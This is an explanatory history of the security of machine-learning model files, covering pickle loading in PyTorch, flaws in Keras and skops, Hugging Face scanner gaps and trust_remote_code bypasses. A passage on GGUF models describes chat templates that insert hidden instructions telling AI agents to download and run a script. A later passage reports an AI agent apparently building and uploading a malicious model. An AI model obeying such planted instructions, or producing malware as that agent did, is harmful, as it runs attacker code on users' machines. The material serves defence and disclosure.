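The 2017 layout shows that the developers were thinking about damaged files, not malicious ones. Each file began with a fixed number identifying it as PyTorch's, but that number was itself stored as a pickle. PyTorch 1.0 had to unpickle the number before checking it, and if it was wrong, reported "Invalid magic number; corrupt file?" By then, any attacker's code there would already have run. The ZIP archive did not remove this risk, because the newer `torch.load` still accepted both older layouts so that users could open models saved over the previous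 three years.

### PyTorch's warnings of 2020 and 2021

The documentation for PyTorch 1.0, from December 2018, had no security warning for `torch.load`. It did have a warning box under `torch.save`, which said that one of Python 2's classes for in-memory files would not work, and a note under `torch.load` on how to avoid filling up GPU memory.

Edgar Andrés Margffoy Tuay added PyTorch's first security warning on 25 January 2020, three years after the public release, according to the line-by-line history of the code. Another developer reworded one line in February. The warning describes pickle as "known to be insecure", explains that a malicious pickle can execute arbitrary code, and ends in bold with "Only load data you trust". Much of the wording matches the warning that Daniel Pope had written for Python's manual five months earlier, so it was probably based partly on his. The first major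 release after the change was version 1.5, which PyTorch (2020) announced on 21 April. On the page for `torch.load`, the warning appeared below the list of arguments, after several paragraphs about moving tensors between devices.

PyTorch's developers could have written such a warning at the start. scikit-learn, a popular Python library for older machine-learning methods, also had its users save models with pickle. *Model persistence*, in the 2016 manual for version 0.18, has a section on security and maintenance that tells readers never to unpickle untrusted data because malicious code could run on loading.

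The next warning came sooner, in time for the first public release of `torch.package` in version 1.9. This PyTorch tool bundles a model with the code it needs, and it also uses pickle. In June 2021, Lele's *Add pickle security warning to package docs* replaced a notice that the module was not yet public with one about the dangers of pickle.

### Whether a data format would have cost much

Elhage considers everything his imaginary researcher does "basically fine", if a little distasteful and risky, as long as only she and her team use the files. They write the code, run it in one place, and take no data from outside. In his view, problems start when people who pickle every day begin using pickle for everything, including files for strangers, and build it into tools that others rely on, with PyTorch as his main example.

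The dates support Elhage's account. PyTorch's developers were saving tensors with pickle in August 2016, when the library had few users besides themselves. After they released it, the same function became the normal way for strangers to exchange models. Elhage is less convincing on why nobody changed the format at that point. The researcher in his account needs pickle to save her own classes and functions, but a state dict leaves those out, so she does not need pickle to save one.

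Critics of pickle can therefore argue that a data format for weights would have taken PyTorch's developers very little work. HDF5 already existed, and a PyTorch developer was recommending it on the forum. Theano could already store its arrays as separate files. PyTorch itself wrote the raw numbers outside the pickle, so only the names and shapes needed another format. When PyTorch's developers added a restricted loader in 2022, the list of permitted types in *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* fit into one sentence.

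Adding a second format would have required extra work. Checkpoints for resuming training also contain the optimizer's state, often in nested tables. Elhage similarly complains that safetensors stores a single flat table of tensors, while researchers often want nested tables and some extra information in the same file. PyTorch's developers would have had to define how to store these, and to maintain the new format alongside pickle for people who save whole models. Batchelder lists several alternatives to pickle but does not rule it out, and thinks the right choice depends on the problem.

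Google's libraries, TensorFlow and JAX, largely avoided pickle, which proves that it was possible. But Elhage is also reluctant to hold up Google's approach as an example to follow, because he believes researchers preferred PyTorch for being easier to learn and modify. His objection is fair for whole models but weak for state dicts, because a researcher would have typed the same line, `torch.save(model.state_dict(), "run.pt")`, whatever format PyTorch used underneath.

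The critics are right about weights, and the best time to act on their argument was 2017, when few model files existed. Every year after that added models that a stricter loader might refuse to open. Elhage, writing while the restricted loader was still optional, said this was why it was off by default. He added that few people turned it on because, without an attacker, doing so could only break things.

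## The belief that trained weights are only data

People often think of a trained model as a table of numbers, so they expect a model loader to work like an image viewer. An image viewer reads color values and draws them, and the image file cannot specify which functions the viewer runs.

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that publicizes software flaws, writes in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that newcomers may assume a trusted library runs only its own code when it loads a model. They may also assume that the loaded model will only calculate predictions and not, for example, contact a network. *On malicious models* (5stars217, 2023) notes that attacks through models surprise people who see a model as a pure function, which takes an input, returns an output and has no other effect.

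The belief is right about the weights themselves, since an array of numbers cannot do anything until a program uses it. But comparing weights to images slightly overstates how safe images are, because opening an image is only as safe as the program that decodes it. TensorFlow's developers keep a short list of formats they consider safe to accept from strangers, based on the track record of the software that reads them. The list includes PNG, BMP and GIF but not JPEG.

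### File names that suggested plain data

People are mistaken when they extend this belief from the weights to the file that holds them, and the usual file names encourage the mistake. PyTorch users often put "weights" or "model" in the name and end it with `.pth` or `.bin`, none of which indicates that the file uses pickle.

In May 2021 a user of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked whether `.pth` files from public repositories needed the same care as `.pkl` files, "given a .pth is meant to contain only model weights". The user already knew that loading a stranger's pickle was unsafe. Someone could therefore know about Python's warning and still not realize that it covered PyTorch's files, though one question can't show how common this confusion was.

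Another user replied within hours that `torch.load` uses pickle. Even so, when someone posted an answer with a pickle that ran code, a commenter pointed out that the test file was not a `.pth` and that the asker would call `torch.load`, not `pickle.load`. The commenter was not sure whether these differences mattered. They did not, because `torch.load` had no restrictions of its own at the time.

The respondent also tested the asker's idea of loading the file inside a container, a partly isolated environment, and saving a fresh copy. The copy was clean, but the attacker's code had already run in the container. The respondent advised trusting a pickle or rejecting it, not trying to clean it.

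Attackers also give malicious files names that make them look like ordinary weights. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository with two malicious pickles called `lora_weights.bin` and `pytorch_lora_weights.bin`. LoRA weights are a small set of extra numbers that adapts an existing model. When Ali loaded the files with `torch.load` in a controlled test, they ran shell commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

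### Caffe, TensorFlow and Keras

The belief was nearly true for Caffe, an early library from the University of California, Berkeley, that was popular with image researchers in the mid-2010s. Caffe stored weights in Protocol Buffers rather than pickle. Protocol Buffers is a Google format in which a schema fixes the fields a file may have and the type of each. A separate text file described the architecture as a list of layers, nearly all of them types built into Caffe. To load the weights, Caffe matched layers by name and copied the numbers in, so a researcher who started with Caffe had good reason to think of a weights file as data.

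TensorFlow's SavedModel format also uses Protocol Buffers, but a SavedModel folder contains a computation graph as well as weights. The graph lists the model's operations and the connections between them. It contains no Python code, but TensorFlow has operations for much more than arithmetic. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used legitimate TensorFlow operations to build models that access files and send network messages while making predictions.

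A copy of TensorFlow's security policy in a software package from November 2019 already has a section titled "TensorFlow models are programs". The current version adds that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code", but is less strict about checkpoints, which hold only values. A checkpoint's risk depends on the code that uses it, such as a program that puts text from the checkpoint into a file path.

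Five years after that copy, people still judged safety by format. *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* (Thoemmes, 2024), a guide from the security company Snyk, lists which formats can contain code that runs during loading. It marks both SavedModel and JSON "No". For SavedModel, that answer is defensible if the harmful operations run only when the model makes predictions, but a reader choosing a format would probably conclude that a stranger's SavedModel is harmless.

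Keras, a library for building networks out of ready-made layers, usually on top of TensorFlow, describes a model's architecture in JSON. Its older files put this description and the weights together in HDF5, the format for scientific arrays. The newer `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with the description in `config.json`. For most layers, the description needs only a type and some settings. But Keras also has a Lambda layer, which lets a developer insert a Python function of their own, for example one that squares its input. Keras saved the function by writing its compiled code into the description as text. In simplified form, the two kinds of entry look like this:

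```
{"class_name": "Dense",  "config": {"units": 10}}
{"class_name": "Lambda", "config": {"function": "(compiled Python code as text)"}}
```

A JSON reader treats both lines as text and numbers. Keras used marshal, Python's format for compiled code, to turn the string in the second line back into a working function, and then ran it. Unlike a pickle, a Keras file could therefore contain an entirely new function.

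Keras 2.13 added a setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, which refuses Lambda code in `.keras` files. Earlier versions had no such check, and the setting did not cover older formats. When CERT/CC raised the problem, Google said it was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already covered it. CERT/CC still published it as a vulnerability in April 2024, to give users a reason to upgrade. It also urged developers to make their software behave as users assume it does, as far as possible. Doing so is better than pointing to a policy, because the people most at risk have never read it.

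### Six flaws in Keras and skops

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two libraries that promised safer loading of complete models, Keras (with safe mode on) and skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for sharing scikit-learn models. Both describe models in JSON. The paper reports six new vulnerabilities, three in each library, all of which let a model file run an attacker's code. The developers have since fixed them.

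The first Keras flaw came from the way Keras finds its layers. Each entry in `config.json` names a Python module and a class inside it, and Keras imports the module and looks up the class. If the name led to an ordinary function instead, Keras accepted it without further checks. An attacker could therefore list a function that runs system commands as a layer, and put its arguments in the fields that normally connect one layer to the next. Keras then called the function while assembling the model, which is much the way a malicious pickle works.

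Keras 3.9 introduced an allowlist of modules, most of them part of Keras itself. Digregorio and colleagues bypassed it with a gadget chain made of Keras's own functions. One internal function switched safe mode off, and the model-loading function could then load further content without protection. In response, Keras's developers changed it to accept only objects designed for saving and to block several internal functions.

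skops asks the user to approve unfamiliar types before it loads a model, but in two of the flaws it checked one name and used another. In one demonstration the user would see `sklearn.SGDRegressor.call`, which looks like part of an ordinary scikit-learn model. skops ignored everything before the last word and ran `operator.call`, a Python function that can call any other function.

The remaining two flaws had little to do with JSON and involved older formats that the libraries still supported behind newer, safer interfaces. Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` when it opened an old HDF5 file, so Lambda code ran even if the user had asked for protection. In skops, the tool that writes a model's description page switched without warning to joblib, a loader based on pickle, whenever the file was not a ZIP archive.

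Google's security team declined to fix the HDF5 flaw, saying that it no longer treated `safe_mode` as a security boundary, but the Keras team fixed the flaw. In another exchange with the researchers, Google's team wrote that a truly safe mode wasn't really possible in Python, because "models are code". Earlier the same year, in *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), Google had advised developers to consider a safe file format before building a model.

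Google's reply is fair for Keras, but too sweeping for model files in general. XGBoost, a popular library for decision-tree models, also saves its models as JSON. Its models all have the same basic structure and the library supplies the code, so the file doesn't have to name Python functions. Like Kellas and colleagues, Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a more expressive format is more dangerous, but they add that much depends on how carefully the loader checks the file. Keras lets developers build almost any model, so its loader has a lot to check. In 2026 another gap was found, in Keras 3.14.0. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12481*, some functions treated safe mode as turned off when it had not been set.

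### Files that Hugging Face labeled "Safe"

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows a label for each. Digregorio and colleagues got permission to upload their malicious demonstration files several weeks after the flaws had become public. Each of these files opened a command shell when loaded. The researchers also uploaded harmless Keras models for comparison. The table gives the results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, whose scanners Hugging Face uses alongside its own pickle scanner and a general antivirus program.

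| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown to users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keras, function posing as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode switched off from inside | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, malicious Lambda in old HDF5 file | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| skops, first mismatched name | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| skops, second mismatched name | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
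| Pickle with a `.skops` ending | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The two malicious skops files got the "Safe" label because none of the scanners supported the format. Hugging Face shows the worst result from any scanner, and a scanner that cannot analyze a file reports "no issue", so a file that none of them can analyze gets the same label as one they have checked and cleared. Yet most of the practitioners the researchers surveyed said such scanning made them more comfortable loading models.

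The pickle scanner relied on file names, as people do. It reported "not a pickle" for the malicious pickle with the `.skops` extension, but recognized the same file when the researchers uploaded it again with extensions such as `.pt` and `.h5`.

### Malicious GGUF models in November 2026

GGUF is a format for running language models on personal computers, with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program written in the Jinja2 language. A language model reads one continuous text, so before each reply the template uses loops and conditions to join the messages and mark who wrote each one. In July 2025, Pillar Security showed in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that the template's author can use the same features to add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

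On 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for attacks of this kind. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that it found five malicious models from two accounts. The number in the title is misleading because it counts 2,428 downloads, which Düzgün acknowledges are not the same as people. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories were for GGUF models, so the scan found about one malicious repository in every 45,000 of these.

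An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models with a Windows trojan after the last tensor. The trojan was a program for spying on and controlling a computer. Loaders never read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The chat templates were harmless until Mir2k replaced them on 26 November. The new templates included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. If the user ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

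The other three models, from the account timdedid, were aimed at AI agents. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Cornelißen found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, though Ollama's website still offered a copy of one timdedid model.

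None of these files ran the attacker's code on loading. A malicious pickle can do so with a single call to `torch.load`, but here a person or an agent also had to act on the model's output. This gives a cautious user a chance to notice the strange command, unless an agent runs commands without asking, in which case the user may not see it in time. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about the files.

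In some programs, a chat template can also run code directly. llama.cpp processes templates in a restricted engine that has no access to Python. But llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, used the unrestricted Jinja2 engine, and OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) describes how a malicious template could run code on the user's machine. In April 2026 CERT/CC reported the same mistake in SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users, where the code ran when a request reached the function for ranking documents. CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers.

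### What the loader does with the file

The danger depends on what a program does with a file's contents, and the format matters because it limits what those contents can be. Even a format made only for tensors can't protect a program that executes something else.

In January 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three such programs. One was a library from NVIDIA, one was from Salesforce, and one was developed by Apple and a Swiss university. All three took a model's settings from its metadata and passed them to Hydra, a configuration tool that builds objects by name. The developers expected the settings to name only their own classes, but Hydra would call any function named there. The Salesforce and Apple libraries stored their weights only in safetensors, but an attacker could still put malicious settings in a file next to the weights for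 Salesforce's library, or in the header of the safetensors file itself for Apple's. Unit 42 had found no real attacks by December 2025, and the developers fixed the flaw in all three libraries.

PyTorch describes safetensors files as free of executable content. That is still true for the safetensors loader, which reads any extra text in the header as text. The problem arose because Apple's library later treated some of that text as instructions.

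The belief is nearly true for a loader that only reads the names, types and sizes of tensors and then copies their numbers. Safetensors also rejects files with extra bytes after the last tensor, which would have stopped Mir2k from hiding a program there. An attacker can still hide malware in the weights, as researchers showed in 2021 by storing it in the least significant digits of the numbers, but another program has to extract and run it. A bug in the loader could also let a malformed file corrupt the computer's memory, as it could in any image viewer.

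But the recipient also needs the architecture code and, for a chat model, a template, which safetensors models keep in a separate file. These can still be dangerous if they come from the same stranger as the weights.

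## How researchers shared checkpoints, from model zoos to Hugging Face

In the early 2010s, researchers who loaded a model file had usually saved it themselves or got it from someone in the same laboratory. Within a few years they were also loading files from other laboratories, then from companies, and eventually from anyone with an account on a website. At each step they knew less about who had made the file, and software handled more of the downloading and loading.

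### Caffe's Model Zoo and links in paper repositories

Caffe's developers at Berkeley opened the Model Zoo in 2014 as a GitHub wiki page listing models from Berkeley and outside contributors. Contributors wrote a short description of each model, with its license and training data, and could store the weights anywhere, including Dropbox. The description could also include a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Caffe's download script used the hash to check the downloaded file.

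The script could not check whether the contributor was honest, but this hardly mattered, because Caffe's weights files contained no instructions. Researchers therefore downloaded strangers' weights without trouble in the first years of model sharing, and those who later moved to PyTorch probably saw no reason to stop.

Researchers who used PyTorch for a paper often put their code on GitHub, which rejects files above 100 MB, and linked to weights stored elsewhere, such as on Google Drive or a university server. Readers who followed the link knew the researchers' names and had perhaps read their paper, so they knew more about the source than many users of model hubs do today. But usually no program checked the file, and the researchers, or anyone who got into their account, could replace it without leaving a trace in the code's history.

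### The hash in torchvision's file names

torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, had a model zoo that only its maintainers could add to. A user who asked for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, got a file called `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`, which the library downloaded and opened with `torch.load`. The eight characters after the hyphen are the beginning of the file's SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. The original downloader calculated the hash of the file it had received and compared the first eight characters with those in the name.

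Eight hexadecimal characters allow 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, so a damaged download has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. But someone can still substitute a malicious file by adding junk to the end and recalculating the hash until the first eight characters match. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes.

The full hash would prevent such a substitution, but it would not show whether the original file's creator meant harm. An attacker can hash a malicious model and put the hash in the filename, just as an honest researcher does. This mattered little for torchvision's own files, since anyone using them had already installed the maintainers' code. But other projects used the same download function with their own links, and the hash then came from the same stranger as the file.

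### PyTorch Hub and the platforms that followed

PyTorch Hub, introduced in 2019, made a stranger's model almost as easy to load as one of torchvision's. To share a model, a developer adds a Python file called `hubconf.py` to a GitHub repository. When a user calls `torch.hub.load` with the repository's name, PyTorch downloads the repository and runs the code that builds the model. Digregorio and colleagues note that developers have to apply for a place on PyTorch's official list, but the function accepts any public repository, and PyTorch Hub doesn't scan the code or check its integrity. A later option, `trust_repo`, can make PyTorch ask the user for confirmation first.

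*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compares PyTorch Hub with Hugging Face, its Chinese counterparts ModelScope and OpenCSG, and OpenMMLab, a collection of image-recognition projects. The table shows the number of repositories on each platform, the share that include their own Python code for loading the model, and the checks in place in October 2025.

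| Platform | Repositories | With their own code | Who can publish | Automatic scanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 1.74% | Anyone | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 3.20% | Anyone | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 4.65% | Anyone | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | Anyone, through GitHub | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | Contributors whose changes the maintainers accept | None documented |

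Only OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before publication, which is manageable with 16 repositories. None of the five platforms offers a full sandbox, an isolated environment where a model's code could run without access to the rest of the machine.

### The growth of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts the files itself and develops Transformers, a popular library for running models. A user passes a name such as `organization/model` to the library's `from_pretrained` function, which downloads and loads the files it needs. The user may never see a file name, so even someone who knows that a `.pkl` file is dangerous gets no reminder.

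*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports copying 63,182 model repositories from Hugging Face in August 2022, nearly all the site had. A crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) returned 2,669,509 on 28 February 2026, and *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) put the number at 2.7 million in April. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports 3,030,698 by 2 September, and Malspark's scan for malicious chat templates on 26 November covered 3,273,389. If the last two counts are comparable, the site was gaining almost 2,900 models a day, far too many for people to review.

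*Paws in the Pickle Jar*, an analysis by the data-software company Splunk, found PyTorch or pickle files in 89,354 repositories in March 2023. They came from 19,459 authors, and few users could have known more than a handful of them.

### Why people shared models and how they chose them

Researchers had good reason to release their models, because people who built on them usually cited the paper. Conferences also encouraged openness. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and asked researchers to share the code for accepted papers. The aim was to let others repeat a result, and a pickled checkpoint works well for that.

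The expense of training also led users to reuse existing models. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked with Hugging Face models, and three said they reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own. Another interviewee described a large language model whose makers knew that something had gone wrong in training but did not retrain it because it was too large.

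The sample was small and unusually experienced. Jiang and colleagues approached the site's most prolific contributors, and those who agreed to talk had published between 4 and 2,500 models each. If these contributors rarely thought about malicious files, less experienced users probably thought about them even less.

Almost all of the participants considered popularity important when choosing a model. One said that a model with many downloads could be a good place to start, and another said that popular models were usually maintained and that popularity could indicate quality. Participants often picked models from large companies such as Google and Meta because they expected these models to have clean training data and be easy to adapt. All of them preferred a model hub to individual GitHub repositories, where they would have had to figure out how the authors' scripts worked.

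When discussing problems, 10 of the 12 interviewees mentioned missing information and 9 mentioned models that did not perform as their authors had claimed. Only three raised security or privacy. They worried about sending sensitive data to Hugging Face's servers, models trained with bad intentions, and hidden biases in models without training records. None of these worries was about a file that runs code when loaded.

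The participants usually tested models by downloading a few candidates, adapting them to their own task and comparing the results. This is a sensible way to find the most accurate model, but it means loading several strangers' files before deciding which to trust.

Popularity is also weak evidence that a file is harmless, because malicious code can run silently while the model works as expected. It is a fair guide to whether a model works, since many users would notice bad answers. Attackers can also exploit a well-known name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a nearly identical description page. The repository included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. It was among the site's top trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads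 before Hugging Face removed it. Users had to run the script in this case, but the attacker relied on the same trust in names and download counts.

Few model authors gave users better grounds for trust than their reputation. Hugging Face can verify that an organization controls a particular web domain, but Jiang and colleagues found that only 199 of 6,243 organizations (3.19%) had been verified this way. Contributors can also sign their changes with a cryptographic key to prove who made them, and 132 of the 63,182 repositories (0.21%) had signed changes. Both measures identify the author but don't show that a file is safe. One of the most popular models, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no description page.

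Hugging Face's automatic scanning gave users another reason for confidence, as 39 of the 53 practitioners surveyed by Digregorio and colleagues reported.

### The argument that users already ran the authors' code

There is a good argument that none of this made much difference. To use a new model from a paper, a researcher has to install and run the authors' code. If they wanted to steal her passwords, they could do so in the first script she runs, before she opens the checkpoint. A safer format for the weights would not stop them, so loading a pickled checkpoint adds almost nothing to the risk she has already accepted.

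For a paper's repository in 2017, this is close to right, provided that the same people controlled the code and the weights and that the researcher ran their code without reading it. A careful researcher was in a different position. She could read the scripts, which were often short, and keep using the exact version she had read. This is called pinning a version, and it protects her from later changes. But the scripts might contain something like this:

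```python
model = build_model()                              # code she has read
weights = torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url(LINK) # a file she has not read
model.load_state_dict(weights)
```

The second line downloads a file if the machine doesn't already have a copy and, in older versions of PyTorch, loads it with unrestricted pickle. Anyone who can change the file behind the link can then run code on her machine without changing the code she reviewed. Elhage accepts that malicious code and malicious weights are both dangerous, but for this reason considers the pickle in some sense worse.

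He suggests, speculatively, that Python could require programs to list the hashes of the pickles they are allowed to load. Someone would inspect each file once, and the program would then reject any replacement. A full hash, unlike torchvision's eight characters, would make it practically impossible to substitute a different file. A malicious file would still be dangerous if the inspector missed the problem, but under this scheme pickles would be no harder to manage than other third-party software.

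A public script can be vetted even if hardly any of its users read the code, and the people Jiang and colleagues interviewed didn't want to spend their time on GitHub scripts. One careful reader can warn all the other users, and a company can have its security staff approve a version for everybody. Neither helps much if the script then fetches an unexamined file from somewhere else.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the code and the weights increasingly came from different people. Someone who loads a model with Transformers usually runs code from Hugging Face's developers, which many people use and inspect, but the weights come from an author they may know nothing about. Only 1.74% of the Hugging Face repositories that Siddiq and colleagues examined included their own code for loading the model. For the other 98%, the argument works only if the user gets code from the same author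 elsewhere, such as a paper's GitHub page. The figure counts repositories rather than downloads, and some very popular models include their own code, so the argument covers more actual use than 1.74% suggests. Still, it was much stronger when the same researchers released both the code and the weights, before model hubs separated them.

### The trust_remote_code option

Some new models need calculations that are not yet in Transformers, so their developers have to supply the code. The model's configuration file can point to Python files in the same repository, and Transformers will download and run them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used language model from China whose repository contains a Python file that defines its settings.

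For models like this, the argument about running the authors' code is nearly right again. A user who sets the option without reading the files gains little from having the weights in a safe format. But unlike the old `torch.load`, which gave no hint that it could run code, the ordinary call won't run a repository's code unless the user sets an option whose name includes both "trust" and "code".

The option's name confused some users. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions of this option and PyTorch Hub's `trust_repo`, and found that many users thought it only allowed a library to load a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a revision, which pins the version of the repository. The two settings are best used together, because permission to run code is much safer when it applies only to a version that somebody has read. Some developers avoided the option by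 editing their own copies of the files or asking for the model to be added to the official library.

The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Meta and Alibaba released major models that month, and Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to the many adaptations that followed. A popular release can therefore produce thousands of repositories from less familiar authors in a few weeks, when people are most eager to try them.

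### Ways around the permission in 2026

An option like this protects users only if the software checks for permission at the right moment. In July 2026, the security company Zafran disclosed flaws that let a repository run code without permission in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. An attacker could bypass the check by supplying different content to the two steps, much as in the skops flaws.

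One of the flaws let an attacker run code by uploading a file named `None.py` to a model repository. If the user had not asked for a custom pipeline (the program that runs the model's steps in order), the loader put Python's empty value, `None`, into the name of the file it was looking for. It then ran `None.py` if the repository contained it, and the permission check didn't look for this file.

Another flaw depended on timing. Diffusers made two requests to Hugging Face but checked only the configuration from the first. An attacker who changed the configuration between the requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests, could get new code past the check. Hitting that gap for one particular user would be difficult, but an attacker who briefly changed a popular model's configuration could expect to catch some of the people downloading the model for the first time. Hugging Face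 had fixed the flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

A less serious flaw affected Transformers. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's text-generation code on the user's disk before prompting for permission to run it. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed. CERT/CC warned that the code might run later if a trusted model used the same storage folder. Hugging Face had not released a fix when CERT/CC published the warning on 1 September.

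In November, attackers used the option as designed. The fake language model that JFrog found on Hugging Face contained two malicious pickles and a configuration file that pointed to malicious Python files. As ThreatRoundup explains, the Python files ran before Transformers read any weights if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`. JFrog was highly confident that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, though nobody has identified the person directing it. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and tested the fake model 14 seconds after uploading it.

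The account's second model, published five hours later under a different name, relied only on the option. It contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day.

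## Early warnings about malicious model files, 2011 to 2022

Security researchers demonstrated attacks with pickle years before most people had reason to download a model. Two demonstrations in 2011 dealt with network services. In 2021 a security firm applied the same technique to model files and released a tool for examining them, but by then pickle was the usual format for sharing models.

### Attacks on network services in 2011

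In *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011), Nelson Elhage, who did not yet work in machine learning, described an attack on a server that was part of somebody else's project. He had noticed that the server accepted pickles over the network, and few of the friends he asked knew how easy that made the server to attack.

The server's programmer had tried to prevent forgery by including a signed token in each request, so that the server could reject tokens it had not issued. But the token was a pickle, and the server had to unpickle it to read the signature, so an attacker's code ran before the server could check the signature.

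Elhage wrote that nothing in the post was new, and he was right, since Epler had published a working exploit in 2002. Elhage hoped to show programmers who had seen Python's warning how little skill an attacker needed.

In August 2011, Marco Slaviero of the security firm SensePost presented *Sour Pickles* at the Black Hat security conference. The abstract described published exploits as only toy examples. The talk was for people who had already found a program that loaded untrusted pickles and wanted to know what they could do with it.

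Slaviero's accompanying paper, *Sour Pickles*, treats the unpickler as a very simple computer with a few dozen instructions and some working memory. It cannot compare values or choose between two paths. Its power comes from two instructions, `GLOBAL`, which finds a function or class by name, and `REDUCE`, which calls it. Slaviero combined these instructions into longer programs and released two tools, one that translated simple Python into pickle instructions and another that inserted them into an existing pickle.

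He also explained how to keep the victim from noticing. If the added instructions come first and leave the working memory as it was, the unpickler still builds the original object. The later demonstrations with models relied on this technique.

Slaviero listed three ways a malicious pickle could reach its victim: the sender could be malicious, or somebody could alter the file in transit or in storage. All three apply to a checkpoint downloaded from a stranger's link, but he did not discuss models. His brief survey of public code found a flaw in one scientific library, PyTables, which researchers used for large datasets in fields such as geoscience. In some circumstances PyTables unpickled the title of a new table, so a program that let strangers choose the title could also let them run code. PyTables' documentation did not mention this.

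Slaviero advised trusting a pickle completely or discarding it. He distrusted allowlists because he had escaped from a supposedly safe unpickler that permitted only four of Python's built-in functions. That is a good argument against allowing general-purpose functions, but a much weaker one against allowing only plain data types.

According to SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011), the talk also demonstrated bugs in web applications, peer-to-peer software, a security product and Red Hat's version of Linux. The audience could reasonably have concluded that pickle was a problem for people who ran servers.

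### Trail of Bits and the PyTorch issue

On 25 January 2021, Trail of Bits reported its concerns about shared models to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding warnings. They checked models for quality and usefulness before listing them on PyTorch Hub, but did not investigate the publishers or carefully audit the code. Trail of Bits had recommended a safer format, but the maintainers did not appear to be adopting one. They considered it the user's job to find out where a model came from and decide whether to trust it.

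In February a developer called KOLANICH raised the same problem publicly in PyTorch's repository. According to *Trail of Bits security peeps emit tool to weaponize Python's insecure pickle*, KOLANICH wrote that pickle "can be used to hide backdoors" and complained that many projects kept using `torch.save` and `torch.load`. Other developers replied that a warning already existed and discussed what else to do.

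This was probably issue 52596. PyTorch's developers cited that issue in 2022 when they added `weights_only`, an optional restricted loader, and said the option addressed it "to some extent". A separate, slightly older issue, 52181, was a request for a safe way to load only weights by default.

Trail of Bits published *Never a dill moment* in March 2021. Evan Sultanik and colleagues wrote it for machine-learning practitioners as well as security engineers, and noted that many people who load models have no background in computer science. None of the machine-learning libraries they inspected limited which functions a pickle file could call.

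The firm also released Fickling, a tool that works through a pickle's instructions without carrying them out and prints an equivalent Python program. Trail of Bits demonstrated it on a small list to which the tool had added a harmless call:

```python
_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')
result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]
```

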